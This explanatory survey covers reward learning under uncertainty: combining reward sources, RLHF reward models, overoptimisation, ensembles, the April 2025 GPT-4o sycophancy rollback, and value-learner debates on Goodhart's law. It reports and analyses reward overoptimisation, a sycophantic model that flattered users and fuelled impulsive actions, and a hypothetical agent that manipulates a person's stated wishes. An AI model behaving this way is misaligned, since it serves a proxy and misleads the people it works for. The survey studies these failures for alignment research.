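When b is 0.7, about 70% of the paths in Alice's set end with cake and 30% with toast. Repeating the process gives a range of reward functions, from ones that strongly favour cake to ones that strongly favour toast.

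This kind of IRL matches the average features of the paths it is given, so every sample leads to behaviour whose average features are between those of the two sources. If neither source's behaviour ever includes nuts, no sample's behaviour does, so MIRD meets the strong version of the third requirement. It also meets the fourth if b is equally likely to favour either source.

The same fact gives the method's regret guarantee. True reward is a weighted sum of the features, so if a sample's features are a mixture of the two sources' features, its true reward is the same mixture of theirs:

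true reward from a sample = α × (true reward from source 1) + (1 − α) × (true reward from source 2)

where α is between 0 and 1. If following the first source would earn Alice 10 and following the second would earn her 2, any sample earns her at least 2. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this the best possible bound for following a reward function from a combined distribution.

The guarantee applies only in the environment where the AI ran the inference, and only to an agent that plans with the same degree of randomness as the IRL model and follows one sample rather than averaging all of them. If both sources lead to disaster, every sample may too.

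MIRD fails the first requirement, and usually the second, because it doesn't account for the possibility that each source is right about different features. A variant called MIRD-IF (for "independent features") draws its paths from every combination of the two sources' weights. It meets the first, second and fourth requirements, but only a weak version of the third, which applies when all those combinations lead to the same behaviour.

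### Cake, toast or pasta

Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared seven ways of combining rewards in a small cooking world. A robot can turn flour into dough or pasta, and dough into cake or avocado toast. None of these steps can be undone, so a cautious robot should stop before it loses an option that might matter. To make it do so, they penalised each action by how much it reduced the reward the robot could still achieve under the reward functions in its distribution.

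In the first test, one source gave cake 3 points and toast 0, and the other gave toast 3 and cake 0. Both gave pasta 1. The robot using MIRD made dough and kept both cake and toast possible. It didn't save the flour because none of its simulated paths had ended with pasta. The robot using MIRD-IF left the flour alone because its distribution included a reward function that combined one source's zero for cake with the other's zero for toast, making pasta the best food.

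Either robot could be right. If Alice wants cake or toast, making dough brings her closer to it. But if both sources are wrong, one about cake and the other about toast, making dough destroys her chance of pasta. The experiment shows the trade-off between informativeness and robustness, but it can't show which is better for a real person. That depends on how often both sources are wrong at once.

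Another test gave the two sources rewards of different sizes. Toast was worth 1 under one source, and cake was worth between 0.01 and 0.7 under the other. Adding the rewards always led the robot to make toast. MIRD and MIRD-IF favored the larger reward least often, though they sometimes made the robot do nothing when it could safely have made dough.

In a third test, both sources favoured cake. One method treated them as noisy measurements of the true weights and multiplied their likelihoods in the usual way. This left some probability that cake had a negative reward, so the robot didn't bake one. The robot baked the cake with each of the other six methods.

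These demonstrations use a tiny world with known rules. MIRD needs a full run of IRL for every sample, which could take a great deal of computation in a realistic environment. Krasheninnikov and colleagues chose some of the method's requirements to suit an AI that asks questions, but did not test the method with one.

### Which kinds of feedback to combine

Asking for the right kind of evidence may avoid some conflicts, or at least expose them sooner. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how far different kinds of feedback can narrow down a reward function if the person never makes a mistake. With unlimited feedback, comparisons leave the fewest possible reward functions, because a person can rank any two paths, including bad ones and ones that start in different places. Demonstrations show only which path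 is best from a given start, and an emergency stop compares a path only with a shortened version of itself.

In their example, demonstrations did best when there were only five pieces of feedback. One demonstration implies that the chosen path is at least as good as every alternative, while a comparison rules out only one ordering. Jeon and colleagues had found the same pattern when an AI could choose which type of feedback to ask for. Demonstrations were most useful at first, and comparisons later, for fine-tuning.

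The content of the questions matters too. In a grid world with lava, Larian and colleagues found that random emergency stops were more useful than comparisons between random pairs of paths. The stops came just before the robot entered lava, while the paths in a pair rarely differed in how much lava they touched. They also proved that even unlimited feedback of every kind can leave the reward ambiguous if it all comes from one environment. Their teaching method therefore picks a varied set of environments, then the questions. Rewards learned this way led to almost no loss on unseen layouts, whereas the same amount of randomly chosen feedback led to clear losses.

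This analysis leaves out error, which is why sources conflict. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an AI combines demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops, some of them faulty. Their method gives each kind of feedback its own likelihood and trains neural networks to approximate a single posterior over reward functions. It did much better than training a separate reward model on each source and averaging the results, because separate models put their rewards on different scales.

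The sources also had different strengths. Demonstrations gave confident estimates along the expert's path but little information elsewhere. Comparisons gave information about more places, but sometimes led to high reward estimates for places the agent merely passed through often. Ratings reliably identified the goal, and stops identified what to avoid. Combining sources usually gave the best results, but in the grid worlds, one informative source often beat a mixture when Baur and colleagues held the total amount of feedback fixed.

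They then corrupted one source at a time, for example by making the simulated people noisier than the model assumed. When the faulty source was comparisons, ratings or stops, the combined method kept at least 90% of its normal performance, while an AI with only the faulty source fell to as little as 10%. Faulty demonstrations cut the combined method's performance much further, to 38–50% of normal, about as low as when all four sources were faulty.

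This need not contradict Krasheninnikov and colleagues, even though Baur's team also multiply likelihoods. The faults Baur's team tested were mostly extra noise, which tends to cancel out as evidence accumulates. Temptation pushes Alice towards cake every evening, and a wish to impress her friends pushes her towards saying "toast" in every conversation. Errors like these do not cancel out, and the team's experiments, which used only simulated feedback, did not test them.

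## Preference learning in language models

Comparisons are the evidence that developers rely on most when they train a chatbot to behave as people want. The standard method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), has three steps:

1. People read a prompt with two answers and pick the better one.
2. Developers fit a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score, so that the answers people picked tend to score higher.
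3. They train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

The reward model is usually a single reward function, with no record of the others that would have fitted the same comparisons.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The usual observation model is the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(a) is the score of answer a, the *Bradley–Terry model* is

P(a preferred to b) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

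This is the Boltzmann formula for a choice between two options, with β set to 1. It predicts that when one answer is 2 points better than the other, people pick it 88% of the time.

The reward model is typically a pretrained language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. Developers fit it by adjusting its parameters until the average of −log P(the choice the person made) across the comparisons stops falling. The value for a single comparison is 0.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

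Developers then train the language model to maximise

average reward − λ × (KL divergence from the starting model)

The second term is a penalty for moving away from how the model behaved before this training. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, give the well-known solution:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ λ)

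Suppose two answers to a prompt were equally likely at first, and the reward model scores one of them 2 points higher. That answer becomes 7.4 times as likely as the other when λ = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when λ = 0.2. If the 2-point difference was a mistake, the language model with λ = 0.2 will still give the higher-scored answer instead of the other almost every time.

A simpler method, *best-of-n*, leaves the language model unchanged. It generates n answers and returns the one with the highest score.

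### One reward function out of many

Suppose the reward model uses two features of an answer, whether it is accurate and whether it is a list. The score is the sum of the weights of the features the answer has. In every comparison in the data, one answer is an accurate list and the other is inaccurate prose, and people pick the accurate list 88% of the time.

The Bradley–Terry model fits these comparisons perfectly whenever the two weights add up to ln(0.88 ÷ 0.12), which is about 2. The data can't determine how to split the 2 points between accuracy and lists. Since the features always occur together, each step of the fitting program changes both weights by the same amount, and the split depends on where the weights started:

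| Starting weights (accuracy, list) | Fitted weights | Score of accurate prose | Score of an inaccurate list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5, −0.5 | 1.5, 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| −1, 1 | 0, 2 | 0 | 2 |

All three reward models make the same predictions about the kind of comparison in the data, so testing them on more comparisons of that kind wouldn't reveal any difference. But a language model trained on the last one would learn to write lists, and its training wouldn't reward making them accurate.

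A posterior would show the problem. If the AI started with independent normal priors for the two weights, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, enough comparisons would make it almost certain that an accurate list scores 2. Its estimate for an inaccurate list would be 1, but with a standard deviation of 0.7. The first reward model in the table outputs the same two scores without indicating that the 1 is a guess.

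Real reward models behave similarly. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same human comparisons to produce 25 reward models. They repeated this for three model sizes and two tasks, summarising posts and answering as a helpful assistant. Within each set of 25, accuracy on held-out comparisons had a standard deviation of at most 0.8 percentage points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 new answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

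Starting from a different company's model might matter even more than changing the random seed. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on Llama and Gemma, two families of language models. The reward models' values differed systematically even when the data and training settings were identical, and the researchers traced the differences to the base models.

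Comparisons leave the zero point undetermined, as Alice's choices did. Here it can differ from prompt to prompt, because people compare only answers to the same prompt. This makes uncertainty hard to measure. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, point out that two reward models may give the same answer very different scores because they rate its quality differently or because they have different zero points.

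### When raters differ in ways the model cannot see

Developers usually pool comparisons from many people, and the reward model's input doesn't include who made each choice. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects the choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the instructions they were given, or whether they were tired.

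With enough data, and with every pair of answers compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry reward model provably ranks answers by their *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all alternatives. This ranking can be very different from a ranking by average welfare.

Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the chatbot can recommend a private admissions coach or explain the grant, and that each rater always picks the answer that is better for them:

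| Raters | Share | Value of coach advice | Value of grant information |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 80% | 1 | 0 |
| Low-income | 20% | 0 | 10 |
| Average welfare | | 0.8 | 2 |

The grant information is better by 1.2 on average. But 80% of raters pick the coach advice, so the reward model scores the coach advice ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 1.39 higher, and the trained chatbot gives students that advice.

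If the grant information were worth only 2 to low-income students, the coach advice would be better on average, but the raters would make the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, because of such cases, no method can always recover the ranking by average welfare from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

The ranking also depends on what else is in the dataset. Suppose it includes four vague answers. High-income students like them less than either the coach advice or the grant information, while low-income students like them more than the coach advice but less than the grant information. The coach advice still wins 80% of the time against each alternative. The grant information wins 20% of the time against the coach advice and 100% of the time against each vague answer, for an average of 84%. The reward model now ranks the grant information first, although nobody has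 changed their mind about either answer. Results like this also give raters a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. High-income raters could restore the coach advice to first place by claiming to prefer the vague answers to the grant information.

The fitted ranking usually matches the ranking by average welfare if the hidden differences are independent and have the same distribution for every answer, as with ordinary random noise. Average welfare isn't obviously the right target either, since it could let a small group with extreme preferences decide what everyone gets, which Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge could be dangerous. But developers who use the standard method are using the Borda count, even if they don't intend to.

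Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest fitting a distribution of scores for each answer instead of one number. They tested this on an Anthropic dataset in which half the comparisons show which answer is more helpful and the other half show which is less harmful. A standard reward model trained on both halves preferred the harmful answer to 25.1% of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. A model that fitted distributions preferred the harmful answer to 32.1% of them when answers were compared by their average scores, but 13.4% when they were compared by scores near the bottom of their distributions. It picked the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts 66.2% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

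This spread measures disagreement among the judgements rather than a lack of data, so it remains however many comparisons the developers collect. Pessimism doesn't always help either. In the college example, each answer is worth 0 to the group that likes it less, so pessimism doesn't favour either one.

### Optimising the fitted reward too far

*Overoptimisation* happens when training keeps raising the reward model's score while the answers get worse by people's actual standards. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, optimised answers against the smaller models, and tracked how the gold model scored those answers.

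The gold score rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the formulas that fitted best were

- best-of-n: gain in gold score = d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: gain in gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

where a and b depend on the method, the size of the reward model and the amount of data. For best-of-n, the gain is highest at d = a ÷ (2b) and is gone at twice that distance. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Searching through more answers than that would make the result worse. Gao and colleagues found the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

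The reward models probably had systematic errors that optimisation could exploit, because random noise would not explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the errors were independent of the true reward and either normally distributed or small, the true reward would keep rising with the score, only more slowly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar fall for methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

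How far it is safe to optimise should depend on how much data there is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit for a simplified case in which the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed:

gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1, increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the most that any method could gain by only 37%, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. The formula also suggests that K should grow roughly with log M, so each doubling of the data would justify about 0.7 more KL divergence.

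Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted shape with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. A curve based on √log M explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gold score. For the smallest reward models, a curve based on log M fitted about equally well. The independence assumption means that comparisons give no information about answers outside the dataset, although real reward models generalise to some extent. Somewhat surprisingly, the formula still fits when the test prompts are new.

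### Ensembles and what they miss

If several reward models fit the data, developers can train more than one and be cautious where they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested this with groups of five models. The researchers combined the five scores using the average, the lowest, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. To imitate disagreement between human raters, they also ran versions with 25% of the labels wrong.

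With best-of-n, ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by about 30% when the labels were correct and by up to about 75% when they were noisy. The two cautious rules led to no overoptimisation, but the plain average still led to some when the labels were noisy. With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty to avoid overoptimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which made the results noticeably worse.

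Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results using human comparisons. Their ensembles improved the answers, especially when the members came from different pretraining runs. In one test of best-of-n summaries, an evaluator preferred the ensemble's choice to an ordinary summary 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a single reward model's choice. But all five members sometimes made the same error. In the assistant data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After the language model was trained against the ensemble, about half of its answers were lists. Summaries also became twice as long when the model was rewarded for quality, and left out many of their numbers when it was rewarded for factual accuracy.

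In the two-weight example, if all five ensemble members start with both weights near 0, they all end up giving lists about 1 point. They agree because they started with similar weights, so their agreement is no evidence that people like lists. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles often underestimate uncertainty about answers far from the training data, where optimisation tends to lead.

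### Reward models that estimate their own uncertainty

More recent methods try to give each score a margin of error. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) proposes a reward model that outputs several quantiles of the reward. Training uses the median as the score and the width of an interval around it as the measure of uncertainty.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four other designs: two kinds of ensemble, a method that randomly switches off parts of the network, and a Bayesian final layer. None was consistently best. Starting from a model already tuned to predict preferences often mattered more than the choice of design. Gains shrank as models got larger, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. They didn't test whether better uncertainty estimates lead to better language models after training.

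Developers also need a rule for turning an uncertain score into a reward. Hahami and colleagues show that the three rules Coste's team used are all related to one formula:

cautious reward = −τ × log(average of exp(−r ÷ τ))

The average is over the possible scores r, and a lower τ means more caution. Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer 2 points and the other two give it −2. The plain average is 1.2. The cautious reward is 1.06 with τ = 10, −0.46 with τ = 1 and −1.84 with τ = 0.1, so it moves from the average towards the lowest score as τ falls. Subtracting the variance divided by 2τ from the plain average gives the same result if the scores are normally distributed. They aren't in this example, and with τ = 0.1 that rule gives less than −11, far below the score from any of the ten models. Neither rule can correct an error that all the models share. If all ten wrongly give the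 answer 2 points, the cautious reward is 2 for any τ.

Another option is to get a second opinion. Xu and colleagues send the comparisons that their reward model is least sure about to DeepSeek-R1, a larger language model that reasons before it answers. Their reward model scores pairs of answers rather than single ones, which removes the problem with zero points. It estimates its uncertainty from how far a pair is from anything in its training data. The table shows its accuracy on two benchmarks:

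| Comparisons sent to DeepSeek-R1 | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 68.0% |
| 42–44%, chosen at random | 89.1% | 77.1% |
| 42–44%, the most uncertain | 91.6% | 81.9% |
| All | 92.3% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, referring fewer than half the comparisons gave most of the possible improvement. The effect on a trained language model was much smaller. On one test of its answers, the model won 28.1% of the time without referrals, 28.5% with about 18% of comparisons referred at random, and 29.8% with a similar number chosen by uncertainty.

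This method works only if the judge's verdicts match what people want. The judge, DeepSeek-R1, can check a calculation in an answer, but it has no special information about what Alice values. If it also favors lists, as the reward model does, their agreement is weak evidence that the reward model is right. Xu and colleagues mention that the same system could send uncertain cases to people instead.

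People's answers are most useful when the questions are about what the data did not settle. In the two-weight example, the AI should ask people to compare accurate prose with an inaccurate list. If they pick the accurate prose 88% of the time, the accuracy weight must be 2 points higher than the list weight. Since the weights add up to 2, the accuracy weight is 2 and the list weight is 0.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a method of this kind for robot arms. In one example, a user shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee, carefully keeping the mug away from a laptop but paying little attention to its distance from a person. The robot detects which features the demonstrations covered badly. It keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards what it inferred about the distance to the person, and assumes that the user hardly cares about irrelevant objects,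 such as an apple on the table. The questions with the highest expected information gain are then about the distance to the person. The robot also tells the user which feature to focus on.

In simulations with few questions, starting from these corrected beliefs gave results up to 30.8% better than standard active learning. In a study with human users, both the corrected beliefs and the explanations helped significantly, and they worked best together. The method needs a list of candidate features, and a language model labels which are irrelevant. If the model wrongly labels a feature irrelevant, the robot will ask few questions about that feature. Merker and colleagues have not applied the method to chatbots, where nobody has a complete list of the features that matter.

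### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew it within days because the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

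OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals. The update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to answers. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but the ratings can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the changes could still have encouraged flattery in combination. Suppose a flattering answer loses 1 point on the main signal, and each of two changes adds 0.6 points for flattery. With either change alone, a flattering answer still loses 0.4 points overall, but with both it gains 0.2, so training pushes the model towards flattery.

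Before the release, OpenAI had conflicting evidence:

- Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. OpenAI judges such trials by ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model.
- Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and didn't specifically report sycophancy.

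OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The rollout began on 24 April. The company changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to reduce the harm, and began restoring the previous version the next day. It has since said it will block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when user trials look good.

The user trial was weak evidence against the testers' concerns because it had much the same bias as the training signal. If people reward flattery when they rate an answer, they will probably also prefer a flattering model in a trial. Both results depend on the same observation model, in which a thumbs-up means that the answer was good for the user, so they don't independently confirm each other. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's first statement, which said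 that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Someone who asks whether to quit their job can rate the answer immediately but may not know for months whether it was good advice.

Hidden context may also have contributed. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that with 500 million people using ChatGPT every week, no single default personality can suit everyone's preferences. Some users may want encouragement where others want criticism, and pooled ratings can't show which answer suits which user.

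### Comparisons and written guidelines have a context too

In inverse reward design, the AI treats a written reward function as evidence about the situations its designer had in mind. The same reasoning applies to a fitted reward model. Its scores are good evidence of what a particular group of people, following particular instructions, preferred among the answers they saw. The scores may be arbitrary for other answers, such as the inaccurate lists in the two-weight example.

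People who compare answers don't usually see how the language model behaves after training on their choices, whereas Alice watched her robot cross the training map before she stopped editing her reward function. Developers can partly compensate by collecting new comparisons of the trained model's answers and fitting the reward model again. The KL penalty also helps by keeping the trained model near the starting model. But Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the answers people compared often came from a different model, so the penalty doesn't guarantee that the trained model stays near the data.

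To apply IRD to comparisons, an AI would need a record of who made them, what those people were asked and which answers they could choose from. The available answers matter, since adding four vague ones reversed the ranking in the college example. Standard reward models discard most of this information.

AI companies also write guidelines for how their models should behave. OpenAI says its Model Spec gives a clearer view of what the company is aiming for when it trains and evaluates models, so the document is evidence of intent as well as a set of rules. The Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy before the GPT-4o update, but the updated model was sycophantic anyway because the reward signals favoured something else and no pre-release test checked for sycophancy.

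The episode also shows a weakness of reading guidelines literally. If a guideline said only "don't flatter the user", a model could obey it and still fuel someone's anger or encourage an impulsive decision. A model that inferred the reason for the rule would have a better chance of avoiding those too. The expert testers read the Model Spec more in this way. OpenAI describes them as people who had absorbed the Spec's principles and judged whether a model's answers fitted them, and some noticed a problem that the automated tests missed.

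Reading for intent is also risky, because a model that misjudges the intent may disregard a correct rule. The IRD robot made this mistake when it ignored Alice's explicit penalty for lava because her training map had no lava. People often write a rule about a situation because they have not been able to test it. A model should therefore give a guideline's wording a lot of weight in the cases it explicitly covers, and rely more on the guideline's apparent purpose in cases the writers don't seem to have considered.

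## Weighing several reconstructions at once

An AI that can't tell which of two readings of a guideline is right can keep both and judge each action by the two together. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, generalised this idea as the *value learner*. According to LessWrong's *Value learning*, Dewey wanted an alternative to simple reinforcement learning, where an agent maximises a specific reward that can diverge from what people value.

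A value learner has a probability for each candidate utility function. A utility function here is a reward function that scores a whole course of events. For each action, the AI considers every future h that might follow, including everything it would observe along the way:

value of an action = Σₕ P(h | action) × (Σᵤ P(U | h) × U(h))

The inner sum is the average score of that future over the candidates U, weighted by the probabilities the AI would give them after seeing h. These may differ from its current probabilities.

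*Value learners & wireheading* uses the example of a drone that brings someone a sandwich, either at work or at home. Suppose the recipient, Alice, is at work with probability 0.6, and a sandwich is worth 10 to her in the right place and 0 in the wrong one. Flying straight to her office has an expected value of 6. If the drone first messages her to find out where she is, which reduces the value by 1, it can deliver to the right place in either case, so the expected value is 9. Asking has the higher expected value because it leads to better deliveries, so the drone doesn't need a separate goal of asking.

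If the AI updates P(U | h) by Bayes' rule with a correct observation model, no action can raise the probability it expects to give a particular candidate, because the average of its possible future beliefs equals its present belief. But if the AI instead adopted whatever Alice said last, the drone could do well by talking her into wanting the easiest delivery.

### Building in what people already know

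Once the AI has nothing more to learn, P(U | h) is the same in every future, and the formula reduces to maximising one average function. Goodhart's law applies to that function as to any other. In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, Armstrong argues that the average can still be safe to maximise if it includes everything people know about their values, even what they know only in outline.

His example has 1,005 variables, which all start at 0 and can't go below it. The AI knows that people care about 5 of them. It also knows that they care about 100 of the other 1,000, but not which 100. It has a budget of 1,000, and investing x in a variable raises it to √x. Some of the unknown variables are "stiff", which means that they need 40 times as much investment to reach the same level. The table shows the best allocation for three different goals when 40 variables are stiff:

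| What the AI maximises | 5 known variables | 960 ordinary unknown variables | 40 stiff variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 5 known variables | 14.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected average of all 105 that matter | 8.3 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| Expected minimum of all 105 that matter | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The first row is the usual Goodhart failure, where the AI ignores everything nobody has listed. In the second row, each unknown variable gets a tenth of the weight of a known one, because it has a one in ten chance of mattering. This raises the expected total over the 105 variables from 71 to 121.

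The stiff variables still get almost nothing, although people probably care about some of them. This is bad if human values are *fragile*, meaning that losing one important thing can ruin the rest. Armstrong models this fragility by scoring each outcome by the lowest of the 105 variables. With 40 stiff variables, there is about a 99% chance that at least one matters, so the AI raises all 1,005 to the same level.

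Armstrong reports that when only a few variables are stiff, the AI neglects them on the chance that they don't matter. That result seems to require a cost factor much higher than 40. With one stiff variable, bringing it level with the others takes about 4% of the budget and removes a 10% chance of scoring 0, so the AI should do it.

The cautious allocation has an expected total of only 66, lower than the 71 the AI achieved by ignoring the unknown variables completely. It is the best of the three allocations if values are as fragile as the minimum implies, but the worst if they simply add up. Armstrong says a softer version of the minimum would also work and would allow less conservative trade-offs.

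The example also gives the AI a complete list of the variables and the knowledge that more of each is never bad. Armstrong acknowledges that a real AI might have neither. In a 2021 follow-up, *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, he accepts that Goodhart's law will always be a problem when a key variable is missing.

### Three objections

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, once claimed that Bayesian uncertainty solves at least the mildest form of Goodhart's law, in which the highest score is partly due to luck. Demski withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* and raised several objections to relying on a mixture of candidates.

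**The true utility function may not be among the candidates.** Many guarantees for Bayesian methods assume that one of the hypotheses is correct, which researchers call *realisability*. The world is much more complicated than any set of hypotheses an AI could store, and people may not have a single true utility function. Without realisability, the AI's beliefs may keep swinging as evidence comes in, and its estimates may stay consistently too high or too low. Suppose plans it scores above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average. A *calibrated* learner, which corrects its estimates to match its record, would lower those scores and might instead choose a plan it had scored at 0.989. Bayesian learning doesn't guarantee this correction, and calibration gives little protection against extreme plans that the AI has rarely or never tried.

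Armstrong replied that his candidates come from a procedure that builds a person's values from evidence and normative assumptions. The correct values are then among the candidates by definition, as long as the set is large enough. This moves the problem to the normative assumptions, since the wrong assumptions would define the wrong values as correct.

A mixture of half-right functions is another half-right function. It may withstand more optimisation than its members before it fails, but Demski sees no reason why it should withstand unlimited optimisation. Suppose there are ten equally probable candidates, each scoring plans from 0 to 1. An ordinary plan scores 0.8 under all ten. A strange plan scores 0.95 under nine and 0 under the tenth, for an average of 0.855, so an AI that maximises the average chooses it. If the tenth candidate is the true one, the result is as bad as possible.

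In the worst case, the true function needs a probability above ½ to be guaranteed any influence. With probability w, it adds at most w to a plan's average score, while all the others together can add 1 − w. Demski expects real cases to be better, because every serious candidate has to fit the same evidence, so they should agree about a lot. But they will agree mostly about familiar plans. There are far more unfamiliar plans, and a powerful search may find one that scores extremely well under most candidates and terribly under the rest.

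Demski is more attracted to *quantilisation*, which limits the search itself. The AI starts with a distribution of ordinary plans and picks at random from, say, the 1% it scores highest. It is then at most 100 times as likely to pick any given plan as it would be if it picked from the whole distribution. If one ordinary plan in a million is disastrous, the AI's chance of picking a disastrous plan is at most one in 10,000, however inaccurate its scores are.

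**An even split between two goals need not lead to a compromise.** If the AI gives 50% to a utility function that counts paperclips and 50% to one that counts staples, it has no reason to make both, just as Armstrong's robot had no reason to divide its time between the left and right squares. If it can make 100 of either, making only paperclips has an expected value of 50. It might invent an object that works as both, but if it can make only 45 of those, it will prefer to gamble on one goal.

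Armstrong replied that the last two objections depend on utility rising in proportion to resources. If the value of paperclips or staples is the square root of their number, making only paperclips has an expected value of 5, while making 50 of each has an expected value of 7.1. More generally, if the AI knows that the true utility function falls steeply when something important is lost, sacrificing that thing will rarely be worthwhile. Armstrong thought that such information reduces the problem but was not sure it could solve it completely. Demski agreed that some further assumption is needed, but was reluctant to make one about resources and suggested looking instead at how the AI learns its candidate utility functions.

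### Sharing a veto

A commenter on Demski's essay suggested a weaker requirement than realisability. The true utility function doesn't have to be among the candidates as long as, for every plan it would veto, some candidate vetoes that plan too.

Suppose none of the AI's reconstructions of Alice's values mentions the letters in her attic. One forbids throwing away anything handwritten, and another forbids throwing away anything that belonged to a relative. Both are wrong about her, since she doesn't care about old shopping lists or her uncle's golf clubs. Either would save the letters, though an AI that follows both will also keep the shopping lists and golf clubs. Collecting crude prohibitions that together cover every disaster is probably much easier than finding one function that is right about everything.

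Demski thought a formal version of this argument was possible and worth working out. But the requirement isn't enough for an AI that averages the candidates' scores. In the example with ten candidates, one gave the strange plan the lowest possible score, but the other nine scores outweighed it. To prevent this, the AI has to give a candidate's veto more weight than that candidate's probability.

The commenter expected the AI to handle this by asking questions. If a plan is very bad according to even one plausible reconstruction, checking with a person first is usually worthwhile. Demski replied that an AI can't spend unlimited effort settling ever finer details of what people want. At some point it will stop asking and optimise whatever mixture of reconstructions is left.

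### Bargaining among the candidates

Other ways of combining candidates protect the minority better. Demski mentions one that multiplies the utilities instead of adding them, with each candidate's probability as an exponent:

score of a plan = U₁^p₁ × U₂^p₂ × … × Uₙ^pₙ

A plan that scores 0 under any candidate now has a total score of 0. In the ten-candidate example, the ordinary plan scores 0.8 and the strange one scores 0, so the AI chooses the ordinary plan. The AI also has a reason to make both paperclips and staples, because making fifty of each scores √50 × √50 = 50, while making only one kind scores 0.

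With equal weights, this is the rule that the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining between two people, where each person's utility measures how much better off they are than without an agreement. For inferred values, its advantage over averaging is that multiplying one candidate's utilities by 100 doesn't change the ranking of plans, because every plan's score is multiplied by the same factor. In the attic example, the same change to one reconstruction made an averaging AI throw the letters away.

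Instead, the rule depends heavily on the zero point. Suppose 0 means leaving the attic as it is. Throwing everything away is then worse than no agreement under the two reconstructions on which Alice cares about the letters, so the AI rejects it. Keeping the box is better than no agreement under all three. But someone has to decide whether the present state is the right baseline, and it is a poor one if, for example, the house is on fire.

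Bargaining also gives up expected value. If the AI is 90% sure that people want paperclips rather than staples, averaging leads it to make 100 paperclips, with an expected value of 90. The product rule leads it to make 90 paperclips and 10 staples, which has an expected value of 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 10 = 82. In return, the product rule removes the 10% chance that people get nothing they want.

The product rule also lets an implausible candidate block a good plan. Under averaging, a candidate with a probability of 0.1% has little effect. Under the product rule, it lowers the plan's score by only about 0.5% even if it gives the plan 1% of the maximum utility. But if it gives the plan exactly 0, the whole score becomes 0 and the plan is ruled out, so the choice of which candidates to include matters more than their probabilities.

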